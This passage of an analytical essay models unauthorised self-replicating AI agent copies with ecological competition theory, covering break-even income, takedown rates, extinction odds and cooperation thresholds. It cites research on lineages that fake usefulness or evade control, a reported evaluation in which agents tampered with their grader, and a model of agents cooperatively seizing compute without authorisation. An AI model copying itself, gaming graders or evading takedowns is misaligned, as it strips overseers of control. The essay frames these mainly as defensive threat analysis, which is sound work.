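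Ecologists disagree to some extent about how well the evidence supports the rule. In 2005 Miller and others reviewed 1,333 papers that cited David Tilman, the ecologist who developed the R* rule into a general theory of competition. They counted eight experimental papers that supported the rule and five that did not. Wilson and colleagues, in *Is There Really Insufficient Support for Tilman's R* Concept?* (2007), re-examined the same 13 papers and found support in 12. They judged that the remaining experiment did not meet the conditions for a proper test. In a 2007 reply, *Evaluating support for the resource-ratio hypothesis*, Miller, Burns and colleagues said that most well-conducted experiments supported the wider theory, but that there were few of them and most took place in laboratories with freshwater algae and similar organisms.

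Both counts support the rule where its conditions hold. Neither covers anything like a labour market, so the case for applying the rule to agents depends on the mathematics and on how closely a given niche fits the assumptions.

### Authorised agents against copies that face takedowns

Suppose a company openly runs an agent with the same skill and running cost as a copy in the crowding example, and nobody takes it down, so it only has to earn its running cost of $24 a day to break even. Suppose also that a third seller runs a small model that costs $10 a day, including replacement, but satisfies only a quarter of its buyers, so its net pay is $4 a task instead of $16. All three find and complete tasks at the same speed.

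| Type | Break-even income (w*) | Net pay per task (v) | Tasks needed per day | R* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised agent | $24 | $16 | 1.5 | 71 |
| Copy facing takedowns | $32 | $16 | 2 | 100 |
| Cheap weak agent | $10 | $4 | 2.5 | 133 |

The authorised agent displaces both of the others. The weak agent has by far the lowest break-even income but comes last, because it needs 2.5 tasks a day to reach that income. At 100 open tasks, it would do only two a day and earn $8. It could make up for its poor work by finding tasks about 1.9 times as fast as its rivals, which would lower its R* to that of the authorised agent.

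Authorised agents fill a niche when there are about 643 of them. Copies facing takedowns would then each earn $24 a day there, which only covers their bills, so their population would shrink by 1 per cent a day.

The model therefore implies that authorised agents displace unauthorised copies from any niche they share, and that unauthorised copies last only where authorised agents are absent or worse at the work. Nobody has observed this displacement, and three things could delay or reverse it.

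Authorised agents would displace the copies slowly. Both types do the same tasks for the same pay, so their growth rates differ only by the takedown rate, 1 per cent a day. If a single authorised agent entered a niche of 475 copies and its line grew only from earnings, the line would need about 616 days to match their number. Starting with 100 agents would cut this to 156 days. A company with outside money could put 643 agents to work at once, but the copies would still take 69 days to halve. Prices and models change considerably over such periods.

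Overhead also matters, because the rule ranks types by what they need, and a law-abiding owner may need more than the agent's running cost. The authorised agent's only advantage is that it avoids the $8 a day a copy spends on replacement. If its owner paid $8 a day in taxes, insurance and checks on its work, or insisted on that much profit, its R* would rise back to 100 and the two types would tie. At a takedown rate of 0.25 per cent a day, the advantage is only $2 a day.

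The third is a lack of competition among authorised sellers. A single company with the niche to itself would earn the most with about 167 agents, each making $78 a day. That leaves about 375 tasks open, far more than the 100 that copies need, so copies could move in. The copies would then hold open work at 100, and every agent the company added would take work from them and make a profit of $8 a day. The company would therefore gain by expanding until the copies were gone. It would then have to keep about 475 agents at work to stop them coming back. This is similar to limit pricing, in which a firm keeps its prices low enough to deter competitors.

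### Work that authorised agents refuse

Unauthorised copies need not compete for translation jobs. They could instead sell fraud, spam or stolen data, which some buyers pay for and a company that runs its agents openly will not sell. Authorised agents are therefore absent from that market, which is the condition under which copies can persist in the model.

The objection is sound, because the squeeze applies separately to each niche and gives no reason to expect copies to vanish from every kind of work. But copies can still die out in a niche with no authorised rivals. They need enough work there to break even, and illegal work probably attracts more takedowns.

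Suppose such work pays three times as much, $48 a task, but buyers post only 50 tasks a day, so that 100 would be open if no copies took them. If takedowns remove 5 per cent of copies a day, w* is $64, R* is about 62 and the niche supports about 14 copies. At 10 per cent a day, w* is $104 and R* rises to 111, which is more than the niche ever offers, so the copies die out despite the high pay and the absence of authorised agents. All these figures are illustrative. They show that survival depends on the size of the niche and the takedown rate in it, both of which are hard to measure because buyers and sellers hide.

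Copies would also compete with human criminals, who can use the same models as tools, as the freelancers in the previous section do. A person who sells fraud does not need each agent to pay for its own successors. If such people can live on less open work than self-funding copies can, the copies would lose here too under the R* rule. If a small population of copies still survived on illegal work, that work would be a refuge, like the wall of a chemostat for bacteria. The copies would gain nothing in a legal niche that authorised agents had filled, but they could spread into it if those agents withdrew.

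### Competition for two resources

With one resource, only one type survives in the long run. Two resources can support two types under certain conditions, which Tilman (1980) worked out in *Resources* using a graph with the amount of each resource on its own axis.

A type's *zero-growth line* joins all the combinations of the two resources at which its births equal its losses. The type multiplies when resource levels are beyond this line, on the side away from the origin. Its *consumption vector* shows the proportions in which it uses the two resources. The *supply point* marks the amounts that would be available if nobody used them. When a type is alone, resource levels settle at the point on its zero-growth line where its consumption exactly offsets the resupply that moves them back toward the supply point.

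If the zero-growth lines of two types do not cross, one type needs less of both resources and excludes the other. If they cross, both types can hold steady together only at the crossing. Tilman showed that this point is stable only if each type uses relatively more of the resource that limits its own growth more, so that each type holds itself back more than it holds back its rival. The supply point must also lie in the wedge between two lines drawn from the crossing, one along each type's consumption vector. Outside the wedge, one type wins. If each type instead uses relatively more of the resource that limits its rival more, whichever type becomes common first keeps the other out.

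#### Interchangeable resources

Two resources are interchangeable, or *substitutable* in Tilman's terms, if a type can live on either alone. Dollars from two kinds of task are like this. Suppose that translation agents earn 30 cents a day for every open translation and 10 cents for every open data-cleaning job, because they look mainly for translations, and that data agents do the opposite. Each finished task pays $10 and both types need $32 a day. (To keep the lines straight, the example ignores the time that the tasks themselves take.)

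The zero-growth lines cross where 80 tasks of each kind are open. At that point, each type of agent does more of the kind of task it depends on. A translation agent, for example, does 2.4 translations and 0.8 data jobs a day. If 1,000 tasks of each kind would be open without any agents, and half of the open tasks expire each day as before, the two types coexist with about 144 agents each. If only 200 data jobs would be open, the supply point falls outside the wedge where both types coexist. About 166 translation agents then do both kinds of task, and a data agent would earn only $23 a day. Data agents can survive only if more than about 387 data jobs would be open without any agents.

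By the same calculation, unauthorised copies can survive alongside authorised agents if they specialise in different tasks. Suppose the translation agents are unauthorised, with a w* of $32, and the data agents are authorised, with a w* of $24. With 1,000 tasks of each kind, there are about 71 translation agents and 293 data agents. The takedown cost of $8 a day halves the number of translation agents but doesn't eliminate them. They disappear only if somebody authorises an equally good translation agent.

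This result depends on agents keeping to their specialities. Tilman noted that a forager that can search only one patch at a time should go wherever the return is higher and move on when the patch runs low. He called resources used this way *switching* resources. Agents that can take either kind of work and switch between marketplaces would reduce the available work of each kind to the level at which they break even on it alone. If that level were below every specialist's R* for that work, no specialist could survive. General-purpose language models make this more plausible for agents than it is for most animals.

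#### Essential resources

Two resources are essential if a type needs both and a surplus of one cannot make up for a lack of the other. Phosphate and silicate are essential to the algae *Asterionella formosa* and *Cyclotella meneghiniana*. In 1977 Tilman ran 76 long competition experiments with the two species at different ratios of these nutrients. In separate cultures, *Asterionella* reached half its maximum growth rate on about a sixth as much phosphate as *Cyclotella*, while *Cyclotella* needed only about a third as much silicate. *Asterionella* won when phosphate limited both species, and *Cyclotella* won when silicate did. They coexisted when each was short of a different nutrient. The growth measurements from the separate cultures accounted for almost 75 per cent of the variation in the two species' relative abundance along a natural gradient in Lake Michigan.

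Copies need both income and compute, but these may not count as two resources. If providers rent to anyone at a market price, a shortage of compute raises c and P, so the break-even income goes up and open work remains the only resource. Compute becomes a second essential resource when providers ration it with quotas, waiting lists or identity checks, so that an agent with enough money still cannot rent a machine.

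Suppose a niche offers 1,000 tasks a day and only a fixed number of servers is open to such agents. A light agent uses one server and does 2.5 tasks a day, and its population can hold steady with 133 open tasks and 5 free servers. A heavy agent runs a larger model on four servers and does 1.5 better-paid tasks a day. Its population needs only 71 open tasks to hold steady, but it needs 20 free servers so that agents can find replacement machines quickly enough. Both populations can hold steady together only at 133 open tasks and 20 free servers, where the light agents are limited by tasks and the heavy ones by servers.

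| Servers open to the agents | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fewer than about 390 | Only light agents |
| 1,000 | About 266 light and 178 heavy agents |
| More than about 2,500 | Only heavy agents |

The coexistence is stable because heavy agents use relatively more servers and light agents relatively more work, so each type contributes most to the shortage that limits it. Restricting the supply of compute would therefore lower the number of agents and also shift the population toward small models that do a lot of cheap work. A defender who kept looking for heavy users of compute would find fewer of them while most of the agents remained.

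Hsu, Cheng and Hubbell (1981), in *Exploitative Competition of Microorganisms for Two Complementary Nutrients in Continuous Cultures*, confirmed with a full mathematical analysis that competition for two essential nutrients can produce any of the four classical outcomes: the first species wins, the second wins, both coexist, or the winner depends on the starting numbers. According to Brauer, Stomp and Huisman (2012), experiments on bacteria, algae, zooplankton and land plants have tested the prediction that nutrient ratios decide the winner, but ecologists still debate how much the ratio matters compared with the absolute amounts. Both matter in the server example. The ratio of tasks to servers decides which types persist once there is plenty of each, but with fewer than five servers, no type would persist at any ratio.

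### Fluctuating work

The exclusion rule originally held that one resource supports one species, but an exception surprised ecologists in the 1970s. Armstrong and McGehee describe a simulation of two predators that eat the same prey. Predator 1 needs 100 prey to maintain its population and predator 2 needs 110, so predator 1 should win. But predator 1 has a limit to how much it can eat, and when it lives alone with the prey, both populations rise and crash in cycles. The average number of prey over a cycle is above 110, so predator 2 can invade. When predator 2 is common, the prey stay steady at 110, so predator 1 can invade. All three species therefore persist in a repeating cycle.

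The exception requires a resource that reproduces, as prey do. Armstrong and McGehee proved that when species compete for a single non-living resource, such as the nutrient in a chemostat, the species with the lowest R* wins even if growth levels off at high concentrations. Open tasks are more like a nutrient than prey as long as buyers post them at a rate that does not depend on how many are already open. They would be more like prey if tasks led to more tasks, for example because satisfied buyers recruited others.

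Outside fluctuations in the supply of work can also let two types share one resource. Suppose a nimble agent finds work quickly but can do at most 4 tasks a day, while a large-capacity agent finds work more slowly but can do 20. Both earn $16 a task and need $32 a day. With the right search speeds, the nimble agent has an R* of 80 and the large one an R* of 100, so the nimble agent wins when work is steady. If open work instead alternates between none on one day and 480 tasks on the next, the large agent averages $56 a day. The nimble agent averages only $27, below the $32 it needs, because it cannot use most of the surge. Whether both persist depends on how each type changes the swings once it is common.

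A type can gain from fluctuations between busy and quiet periods only if it responds to them differently from its rivals. A copy that differs from its authorised rival only in its takedowns does as many tasks as the rival every day, so its growth rate stays 1 per cent a day lower. For the weak agent in the table, Volterra's subtraction works with the number of tasks done per day in place of R, because all three types there find and do tasks at the same speed.

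### Separate places and separate kinds of work

A niche that looks like one market may be several. *The growth of pure and simple microbial competitors* models two microbes in a tube of flowing liquid. When the liquid mixes only a little, conditions differ along the tube and both microbes can persist. Hsu, in *Models in Microbial Ecology and Related Problems*, surveys models that explain exclusion or coexistence on a single nutrient. For agents, separate marketplaces with their own languages, accounts and ratings would work like poor mixing. Authorised agents could fill one marketplace while copies survived in another that no company had entered.

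Competitors that seem equal may also differ in how they use a resource the observer has not measured. *Stable coexistence of equivalent nutrient competitors through niche differentiation* (Burson, Stomp and colleagues, 2019) found that North Sea plankton that competed equally well for nutrients could coexist because they absorbed different parts of the light spectrum.

Light and heavy agents can divide work similarly even if compute is plentiful. The weak agent in the table lost because buyers rejected three quarters of its $16 jobs. Suppose there are also simple $4 jobs that both agents do reliably. The authorised agent would have to do six a day to cover its $24 daily cost, which gives it an R* of 600 for them. The weak agent would need only 2.5 a day, which gives it an R* of 133, so it would win the simple jobs and still lose the hard ones. An estimate of how many copies a marketplace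 can support should therefore divide the work by price and difficulty, then apply the R* rule to each part to see which type would win it.

### Selection among lineages

The competitors so far had fixed traits, but a lineage whose copies differ slightly from their parents produces its own competitors, as happened with the mutants in Novick and Szilard's long runs. Among copies, the R* rule would favour any inherited change that reduced running costs, improved the work or made takedowns rarer. In the example, halving the takedown rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a day saves $4 a day, as much as cutting the running cost by a sixth. Variants that lose fewer members become more common without any copy intending it, so h may fall over time even if the effort at removal stays constant.

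*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows that a lineage which spends part of its income on helping people need not lose to one that does not, even though the help raises c. In its model, an instance either does something useful for humans and reproduces less as a result, or devotes everything to reproducing. Instances of one lineage share a model and infrastructure, so one failure can hit most of them at once. Humans then restore some of the lost instances, and they may prefer those that had been useful.

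A shared failure matters so much because growth compounds. Suppose two lineages start at equal size. The selfish one grows at 1 per cent a day, and the useful one, which spends money on being useful, grows at 0.8 per cent. After 1,000 days without trouble, the selfish lineage is more than seven times as large as the useful one. Now suppose that one failure in that period destroys 99.9 per cent of the selfish lineage but, because of human help, only half of the useful one. The selfish lineage ends at 22 times its original size and the useful one at about 1,490 times. (These numbers are illustrative and do not come from Lo and Zhao.) The R* rule does not capture this effect because it treats takedowns as independent losses that occur at a steady rate.

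Lo and Zhao find that whether selection favours useful behaviour depends on two thresholds. Humans must be accurate enough at telling useful instances from selfish ones, and lineages must not be too good at restoring themselves without human help. Population growth can also undo the advantage of useful instances, because a fixed capacity for restoration has to cover more of them. Humans may also stop making the effort to choose, because everyone shares the benefit whether or not they do.

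Penalties have a similar weakness. In the model, humans who punish selfish behaviour but judge it imperfectly can favour lineages that appear useful or evade control. Penalties have to be strong enough to remove the advantage of selfishness, but not so strong that pretence or evasion becomes the better strategy. Once the restrictions end, useful behaviour erodes unless something else still rewards it. These results come from a theoretical model in a November 2026 draft and assume that behaviour passes reliably from one generation of instances to the next. But Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

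Their result also affects the competition between authorised agents and copies that pay for their own compute. An authorised agent has somebody who will restart it after a failure, while an unauthorised copy must rely on its lineage's reserves. The authorised agent's advantage may therefore be larger than the $8 a day in the table, though it shrinks as lineages get better at recovering by themselves.

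## Savings, small numbers and cooperation

A lineage with savings can buy new copies even while its income per copy is below the break-even level, w*, so its population can grow for months before it shrinks. A small population can die out by chance even when its income per copy is well above w*. If copies need one another's help, whether the population grows also depends on how many copies it starts with.

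### Algae that grow without nutrient

In Monod's model, growth stops as soon as the nutrient in the water runs out, because the growth rate depends only on the concentration outside the cell. Many algae keep dividing for days after that. In 1968 the marine biologist M. R. Droop published a model that accounts for this by splitting growth into two steps. A cell takes up nutrient at a rate that depends on the concentration in the water, and it grows at a rate that depends on how much nutrient it already holds. That amount is the *cell quota*, Q, and the growth rate is

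μ(Q) = μmax (1 − Qmin/Q)

where Qmin is the quota at which growth stops and μmax is the rate that a cell with an unlimited store would approach.

Once the water holds no more nutrient, each division splits a cell's stored nutrient between the new cells. If no cells leave, the total amount stored stays the same, and the population can grow until every cell is down to Qmin. It is then Q0/Qmin times as large, where Q0 is the quota when the supply ended. According to *Phosphorous Utilization in Microalgae*, phosphorus makes up about 1 per cent of an alga's dry weight where it is scarce and can reach 4 to 6 per cent where it is plentiful. If 1 per cent is close to the minimum, a well-fed population could become four to six times as large on its stores. If Q0 is five times Qmin and μmax is 1 per day, Droop's model predicts that the population doubles in the first day, reaches 3.2 times its original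 size after two days and 4.7 times after four, and then barely grows.

*Metabolic pathway engineering using the central signal processor PII* describes a similar pattern in cyanobacteria. Researchers washed the cells and moved them to a medium without phosphate, where they grew normally for two days. The researchers then diluted the culture fivefold with the same medium, and growth stopped two days later. The cells store phosphate but have no comparable store of potassium, and without potassium their growth rate was almost zero.

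Amirian, Irwin and Finkel (2022), in *Extending the Monod Model of Microbial Growth with Memory*, compared Monod's and Droop's models on four species of marine algae after transfer from a rich medium to one without nitrogen. Monod's model did not explain how growth slowed. Droop's model fit the data well, but it put the maximum growth rate at two to three times the laboratory measurement.

The comparison between an alga's stored nutrients and an agent's savings has limits. *The paradoxes hidden behind the Droop model highlighted by a metabolic approach* (Baroukh, Mairet and Bernard, 2022) questions the common belief that a pool of nitrogen drives growth. In its model of one alga, the proportion of nitrogen falls during starvation because the cells accumulate carbon. *The nutrient status of algal cells in continuous culture* (Droop, 1974) reports that uptake depends on what a cell already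 holds as well as on the surrounding water, which limits how much surplus the cell can take in, whereas a lineage of agents can save any amount of money. A starved cell in Droop's model can also stay at its minimum nutrient content (Qmin) indefinitely, but a copy that has spent its savings still owes rent.

### Growth below break-even

Suppose 100 copies each earn $28 a day, $4 short of break-even in the earlier examples. If the lineage has saved $40,000, it can cover the shortfall of $400 a day and stay at 100 copies for 100 days. It could instead spend all its savings on the first day on 50 more copies at $800 each. An observer would see the population grow by half while every copy was earning too little to replace itself.

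The number of copies can therefore rise or fall whatever their income, at least for a while. The lineage's total wealth is a better guide. Let B be its savings. Each day, income adds N(w − c) to B, and each birth takes P out of it:

dB/dt = N(w − c) − P × births

dN/dt = births − hN

Multiplying the second equation by P and adding it to the first cancels the births:

d(B + PN)/dt = N(w − c − hP) = N(w − w*)

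The left-hand side is the change in the total value of savings and copies, with each copy valued at the price of a new one. This total rises only if income is above w*, whether the lineage saves its money or spends it on growth. In the example, the total starts at $120,000, and each copy earns $4 a day less than w*. The total therefore falls by $400 a day if the lineage stays at 100 copies, and at first by $600 a day if it buys the extra 50.

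Outsiders usually see only a lineage's copies, not its finances. They can still judge whether a growth record is long enough to be informative, because savings run out. A lineage with no income that replaces its losses spends w* per copy per day, so savings of $3,000 per copy would last about 94 days. Growth over a shorter period could come entirely from savings.

### A fleet of servers with €10,000

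Dogariu and Pouwelse ran the actual software for their self-funding servers on a workstation, with a private version of the Bitcoin network and a stand-in for the company that rents out the servers, so a simulated day took about 22 seconds. In the run with €10,000 and no income, the fleet grew to 33 servers by day 25 and stayed near that size until day 48. It then shrank slowly until about day 95 and quickly after that, and no servers were left by day 153.

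The fleet's size depended on how much rent each server had to keep in reserve. The 33 servers shared 3,061 days of rent, so they lasted 93 days on average. Under the default rule of a 90-day reserve and a 40 per cent inheritance, a parent with R days of rent also pays for the child's first 30 days and keeps 0.6R − 6, so it needs at least 160 days to reproduce and still have 90 left. Applied repeatedly to 3,061 days, this rule gives about 28 servers, close to the 33 in the run, where the reserve varied from server to server. If servers had kept no reserve and started with only a 30-day lease, the same money would have paid for about 100 of them, and the fleet would have died out much sooner. The fleet had no income, so its peak of 33 can't be used to estimate how many servers any income could support.

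### Income that followed the fleet

In a second run, Dogariu and Pouwelse gave the first server only about €1,000 but paid the fleet a simulated income. The fleet stayed between roughly 40 and 80 servers for 510 days, with 268 births and 190 deaths. It was not at its carrying capacity, though it looks as if it was.

Crowding caps a population because each copy earns less as copies multiply. Here the total payout rose in proportion to the number of servers, so income per server stayed about the same at any size. The overloaded test network lost about half of the payments, so the payout was set at up to ten times the rent. After those losses, each server received about €15 a day against a rent of €3.27, so this arrangement would not have stopped the fleet from growing.

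The workstation could run only 60 to 80 servers reliably, so Dogariu and Pouwelse stopped all income when the fleet reached 60 servers and resumed it when the number fell to 40. These settings produced the peaks of 70 to 83 servers and the troughs of 37 to 42. The fleet grew past 60 because servers kept buying successors with the money they had left after the payments stopped. The run ended when the workstation crashed.

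The income run shows how averages can mislead. The simulation split each day's payout unevenly, so some servers became rich early and others never caught up. About 160 of 270 servers lived for less than 80 days, and the median life was 60 days. The fleet lasted because a few well-funded servers kept reproducing. The fleet's average income was several times its rent, but a server picked at random would probably have been on its way to running out of money.

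### Whether cautious lineages do better

Each server in the simulation had an inherited trait, *caution*, which determined how many days' rent it had to keep in reserve after reproducing, from 81 for the least cautious to 114 for the most. A child's caution was close to its parent's, with a small random change and a slight pull toward the starting value of 0.5. Dogariu and Pouwelse expected incautious servers to multiply faster while income flowed and cautious ones to survive better when it stopped.

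After day 200, when caution varied enough between servers to compare them, the less cautious half produced 0.0294 births per server per day while income flowed, against 0.0198 for the more cautious half. The more cautious half also died slightly faster during pauses in income, at 0.0088 per day against 0.0066. Dogariu and Pouwelse conclude that selection favoured low caution, and suggest that the pauses were too short for a large reserve to help.

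The data on the fleet's makeup are harder to interpret. Servers fall into three bands by caution, and the middle band's share fell from 43 per cent at day 90 to 16 per cent at day 450. The low band ended at 40 per cent and the high band at 43. Some of this spread would happen without selection, because every server descends from one that started in the middle band. If caution had not affected births and deaths, mutation would eventually have left about 31 per cent of servers in the middle band and 21 per cent in the low one.

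The low band's actual share was about twice that, which fits selection for low caution. But a few lines of descent can make up most of a fleet this small, so chance may also have shifted the shares.

### Losing the first few copies

Break-even income describes averages, so a lineage of one or two copies can die out by chance even if its average income is above break-even. Let b be the chance per day that a copy starts another, and d the chance per day that it disappears. Suppose copies multiply and disappear independently of one another, and let q be the probability that a lineage with one founder eventually dies out.

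The founder's first event is either a loss, with probability d/(b + d), or a birth, with probability b/(b + d). After a loss, the lineage is extinct. After a birth there are two copies, and the lineage dies out only if both of their lines do, which has probability q². Therefore

q = d/(b + d) + b q²/(b + d)

The solutions are q = 1 and q = d/b, and the smaller one is the probability of extinction. If b is no greater than d, extinction is certain. If b is greater than d, one founder's line dies out with probability d/b, and n founders all fail with probability

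(d/b)^n

With b = 0.05 and d = 0.04, the population grows by 1 per cent a day on average, but a single founder's line still dies out 80 per cent of the time. The chance that the whole population dies out is 11 per cent with ten founders and 1 per cent with twenty.

In the earlier examples, d is the takedown rate of 1 per cent a day and b is a copy's daily surplus divided by $800. The table includes the $133 a day that the first copies earn in an empty niche.

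| Income per copy | One founder dies out | Ten founders die out | Founders needed for a risk below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $33 | 89% | 31% | 40 |
| $36 | 67% | 2% | 12 |
| $40 | 50% | 0.1% | 7 |
| $133 | 7% | almost never | 2 |

All four incomes are above the break-even level of $32. A lineage with income just above that level needs dozens of founders to be fairly safe, but two are enough in an empty niche.

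The formula assumes that a birth is equally likely on any day, so it understates the risk of extinction for a founder that must first save $800 and loses its savings in a takedown. At $40 a day, such a founder makes 1.54 copies of itself on average. Its probability of extinction is one divided by that number, or 65 per cent, compared with 50 per cent under the formula. Starting with enough savings to buy a second copy at once cuts a risk of 80 per cent to 64 per cent.

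Chance also distorts the evidence, because the lineages that survive have grown faster than average. With b = 0.05 and d = 0.04, about half of the lineages with one founder die out within 30 days and 72 per cent within 100 days. After 100 days, the average over all lineages is 2.7 copies, but the survivors average 9.6. Estimating growth from a survivor of that size would give 2.3 per cent a day, more than twice the true rate of 1 per cent.

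More founders reduce the risk only if they fail independently. Twenty copies on one host are no safer than a single copy if the host closes all their accounts together. A small population at its limit can also die out through a long run of bad luck, because births there only match losses on average. This is far more likely in a niche that supports 14 copies than in one that supports 475.

### Groups that succeed where individuals fail

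Many animals need one another, but the calculations so far have assumed that copies do not. In 1932 the ecologists Warder Allee and Edith Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone. If the benefit of company is strong enough, a population shrinks when it is below a certain size, called the *Allee threshold*, and grows when it is above that size.

Crawley and Tanaka apply this idea to AI agents. Their units do not buy compute with earnings but gain access to it without authorisation, so prices and income do not appear in the model. In the version without cooperation, each unit tries to add others by itself, and whether the population grows does not depend on its size. In the cooperative version, all N units work on one joint attempt in each interval of length τ. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N) and then adds κN units on average, while a fraction μ of the units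 disappears. On average,

τ dN/dt = N[κ p(N) − μ]

The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ, which Crawley and Tanaka call p_crit.

They derive p(N) by treating an attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each further level of the search resolves the same fraction of the cases that have failed so far, but multiplies the work by a constant factor. If the work that a population can do is proportional to its size, each doubling of N buys the same number of extra levels. The probability of failure then falls as a power of N:

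1 − p(N) = (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here p_ref is the success rate measured in a group of N_ref units, and β is the *collaboration gain*. Doubling the population multiplies the probability of failure by 2^(−β). Setting p(N) equal to p_crit and solving for N gives the threshold:

N_crit = N_ref [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 units succeed 10 per cent of the time, the population needs a success rate of 20 per cent to hold steady, and β is 0.035. The ratio in brackets is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125. Raising it to the power 1/0.035 gives about 28.9, and multiplying by 16 gives a threshold of about 463 units. A laboratory that tested 16 units would see the population shrink, although 500 of the same units would multiply.

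### How firm the threshold is

The power 1/β makes the threshold very sensitive to its inputs. If the 16 units succeeded 15 per cent of the time instead of 10, N_crit would fall from 463 to about 90. If losses were a quarter higher, making p_crit 25 per cent, N_crit would rise to about 2,900.

Evidence on β is thin. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results that OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on two benchmarks, one on software security and one on difficult web searches. Each curve is fitted to only three points, and neither benchmark tests whether agents can add units. For the security benchmark, the fitted β ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other inputs unchanged, N_crit then ranges from about 90 to 1,800. Crawley and Tanaka treat the fits only as a consistency check and do not claim that present populations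 are near a threshold.

The threshold also depends on how well large groups work together. If useful work grows more slowly than the population, as N^0.72, the example's threshold rises to about 1,700. If a shared bottleneck caps useful work, a threshold exists only when β is large enough. If crowding makes large groups less productive than medium-sized ones, the population may grow only within a limited range, which in one example is between about 760 and 2,610 units.

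Their equation follows the average population, which can mislead here even when N is large. Because there is one joint attempt per interval, the whole population gains either κN units or nothing. Suppose κ is 1 and μ is 0.2, which fits the example's ratio. A failed attempt then shrinks the population by 20 per cent, and a successful one increases it by 80 per cent. At a success rate of 20 per cent, the average population stays the same, but a typical population shrinks, because four falls of 20 per cent outweigh one rise of 80 per cent. A typical population grows only if the success rate is above about 27.5 per cent, which takes about 7,800 units, compared with 463 for a rate of 20 per cent. The difference is smaller if each success adds fewer units and losses per interval are lower. With κ at 0.1 and μ at 0.02, a typical population needs about 615 units to grow.

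### Adding scarcity

Above the threshold, the population in Crawley and Tanaka's model grows without end, because κ is constant and compute never runs short. They note that κ should depend on N if it does. A simple way to add scarcity, which is not part of their paper, is to multiply the additions by (1 − N/M), where M is the population at which nothing is left to obtain. The population then grows only if

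p(N)(1 − N/M) > p_crit

The table applies this condition to the example with 16 units.

| M | Population must start above | Growth stops near |
|---|---|---|
| No scarcity | 463 | never |
| 50,000 | 500 | 15,900 |
| 20,000 | 570 | 4,800 |
| 10,000 | no starting size is enough | – |

When M is large, scarcity barely changes the threshold, but it puts a ceiling on the population well below M. As M falls, the threshold and the ceiling move closer together until they meet at an M of about 10,300. Below that, units run short of compute before there are enough of them to succeed often. A defender could therefore prevent growth by limiting the available compute, without removing more units. The exact figures depend on the scarcity term being a straight line, a form chosen for convenience.

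### Cooperation among copies that pay their way

A shared bill is a simpler reason why copies that live on earnings could face an Allee threshold. Suppose a lineage pays a person $200 a day to keep its accounts open, whatever its size. If each copy earns $36 a day, $4 more than its own break-even income of $32, the lineage needs 50 copies to cover the bill. With 10 copies it loses $160 a day, and with 100 it gains $200.

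Such a lineage can use savings to reach its threshold. Ten copies with a little more than $32,000 could buy 40 others at once and would then support themselves, although an audit of the original ten would have shown a steady loss. Crowding lowers income per copy as the lineage grows. If that income fell below $36 before there were 50 copies, the threshold would rise above 50, and in a small enough niche the lineage would never reach it.

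## Testing an estimate against changing conditions

The limit of 475 copies depends on inputs that nobody knows precisely and that change from month to month. An analyst can see which inputs matter by changing them one at a time. The crowding example has running costs of $24 a day, a price of $800 for a new copy (including $80 for set-up), takedowns of 1 per cent a day, 1,000 tasks a day and net pay of $16 per attempt.

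| Change | Break-even income (w*) | Copies at the limit | Takedown rate that ends the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $32 | 475 | 13.7% a day |
| Compute at half the price | $16.40 | 953 | 27.6% a day |
| Takedowns doubled to 2% a day | $40 | 373 | 13.7% a day |
| Half as many tasks | $32 | 225 | 11.3% a day |
| Half the net pay per attempt | $32 | 217 | 5.3% a day |
| Set-up raised from $80 to $800 | $39.20 | 382 | 7.2% a day |

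The last column gives the washout point, where takedowns cost as much as the first copy in an empty niche has left after paying its bills. In the unchanged example, that amount is $109 a day, or 13.7 per cent of the price of a new copy.

### Shrinking a population and ending it

Halving the number of tasks and halving the pay per attempt have almost the same effect on the size of the population, but halving the pay does more to reduce its chances of survival. The size of the population depends on the total pay in the niche, which both changes halve, while survival depends on what a copy can earn when it has no competitors. A busy niche offers a lone copy far more work than it can do, so with half as many tasks it still earns $114 a day, and ending the population takes a takedown rate of 11.3 per cent. With half the pay, it earns $67 a day and a rate of 5.3 per cent is enough.

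Raising the set-up cost to $800, for instance through stricter identity checks, lowers the limit on copies by only a fifth, but it nearly halves the washout point, the takedown rate needed to end the population. Doubling takedowns shrinks the population by about as much but does not change the washout point, so an analyst who counts only copies would underrate the higher set-up cost.

Takedowns alone would have to rise a long way to end this population. The niche supports 217 copies at a takedown rate of 5 per cent a day, 97 at 10 per cent, and 25 at 13 per cent. A group of 25 that loses three copies a day is unlikely to last long. Any other input would also have to change a great deal to cause washout by itself. Task flow would have to fall below 50 a day, net pay per attempt would have to fall below $3.84, or the cost of compute would have to rise to about $102 a day.

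Changing one input at a time misses the effect of several inputs changing together. If the task flow and the pay both halve, the limit is 92 copies, and takedowns of 4.1 per cent a day end the population.

A single mass takedown has a different effect from a higher takedown rate. If a marketplace closed nine tenths of the accounts in one day and then went back to a takedown rate of 1 per cent, the 47 remaining copies would each earn about $122 a day, because they would have little competition. The population would recover to half its old size in about three weeks.

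Takedowns may also become more common as a population grows and attracts attention. Crawley and Tanaka assume a constant loss rate but suggest replacing it with one that rises with population size. Suppose takedowns remove 1 per cent of copies a day when there are 100 copies, and this rate rises in proportion to the population. The population then settles at about 303 copies, with takedowns at 3 per cent a day. Takedowns like these can't cause washout, however high the rate is at large sizes, because the rate falls as the population shrinks.

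### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the best-documented case of a population of machines that pay for themselves out of a limited flow of money. Miners run computers that guess numbers, and a correct guess earns the right to add a block of transactions to Bitcoin's public ledger and collect a reward. The network adjusts the difficulty of the guessing every 2,016 blocks, or about two weeks, so that a block takes ten minutes on average however many machines are running. Since April 2024 the reward has been 3.125 new bitcoins a block, or about 450 a day across all miners, plus small fees. A miner who adds machines gets a larger share of this payout but does not increase the total.

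In Bitcoin mining, revenue per unit of computing power is the total payout divided by total computing power, just as income per copy of an agent in a crowded niche is roughly total pay divided by the number of copies. Ma, Gans and Tourky showed in *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining* that, for a given reward, free entry alone determines how many resources mining uses, so the difficulty adjustment does not reduce them.

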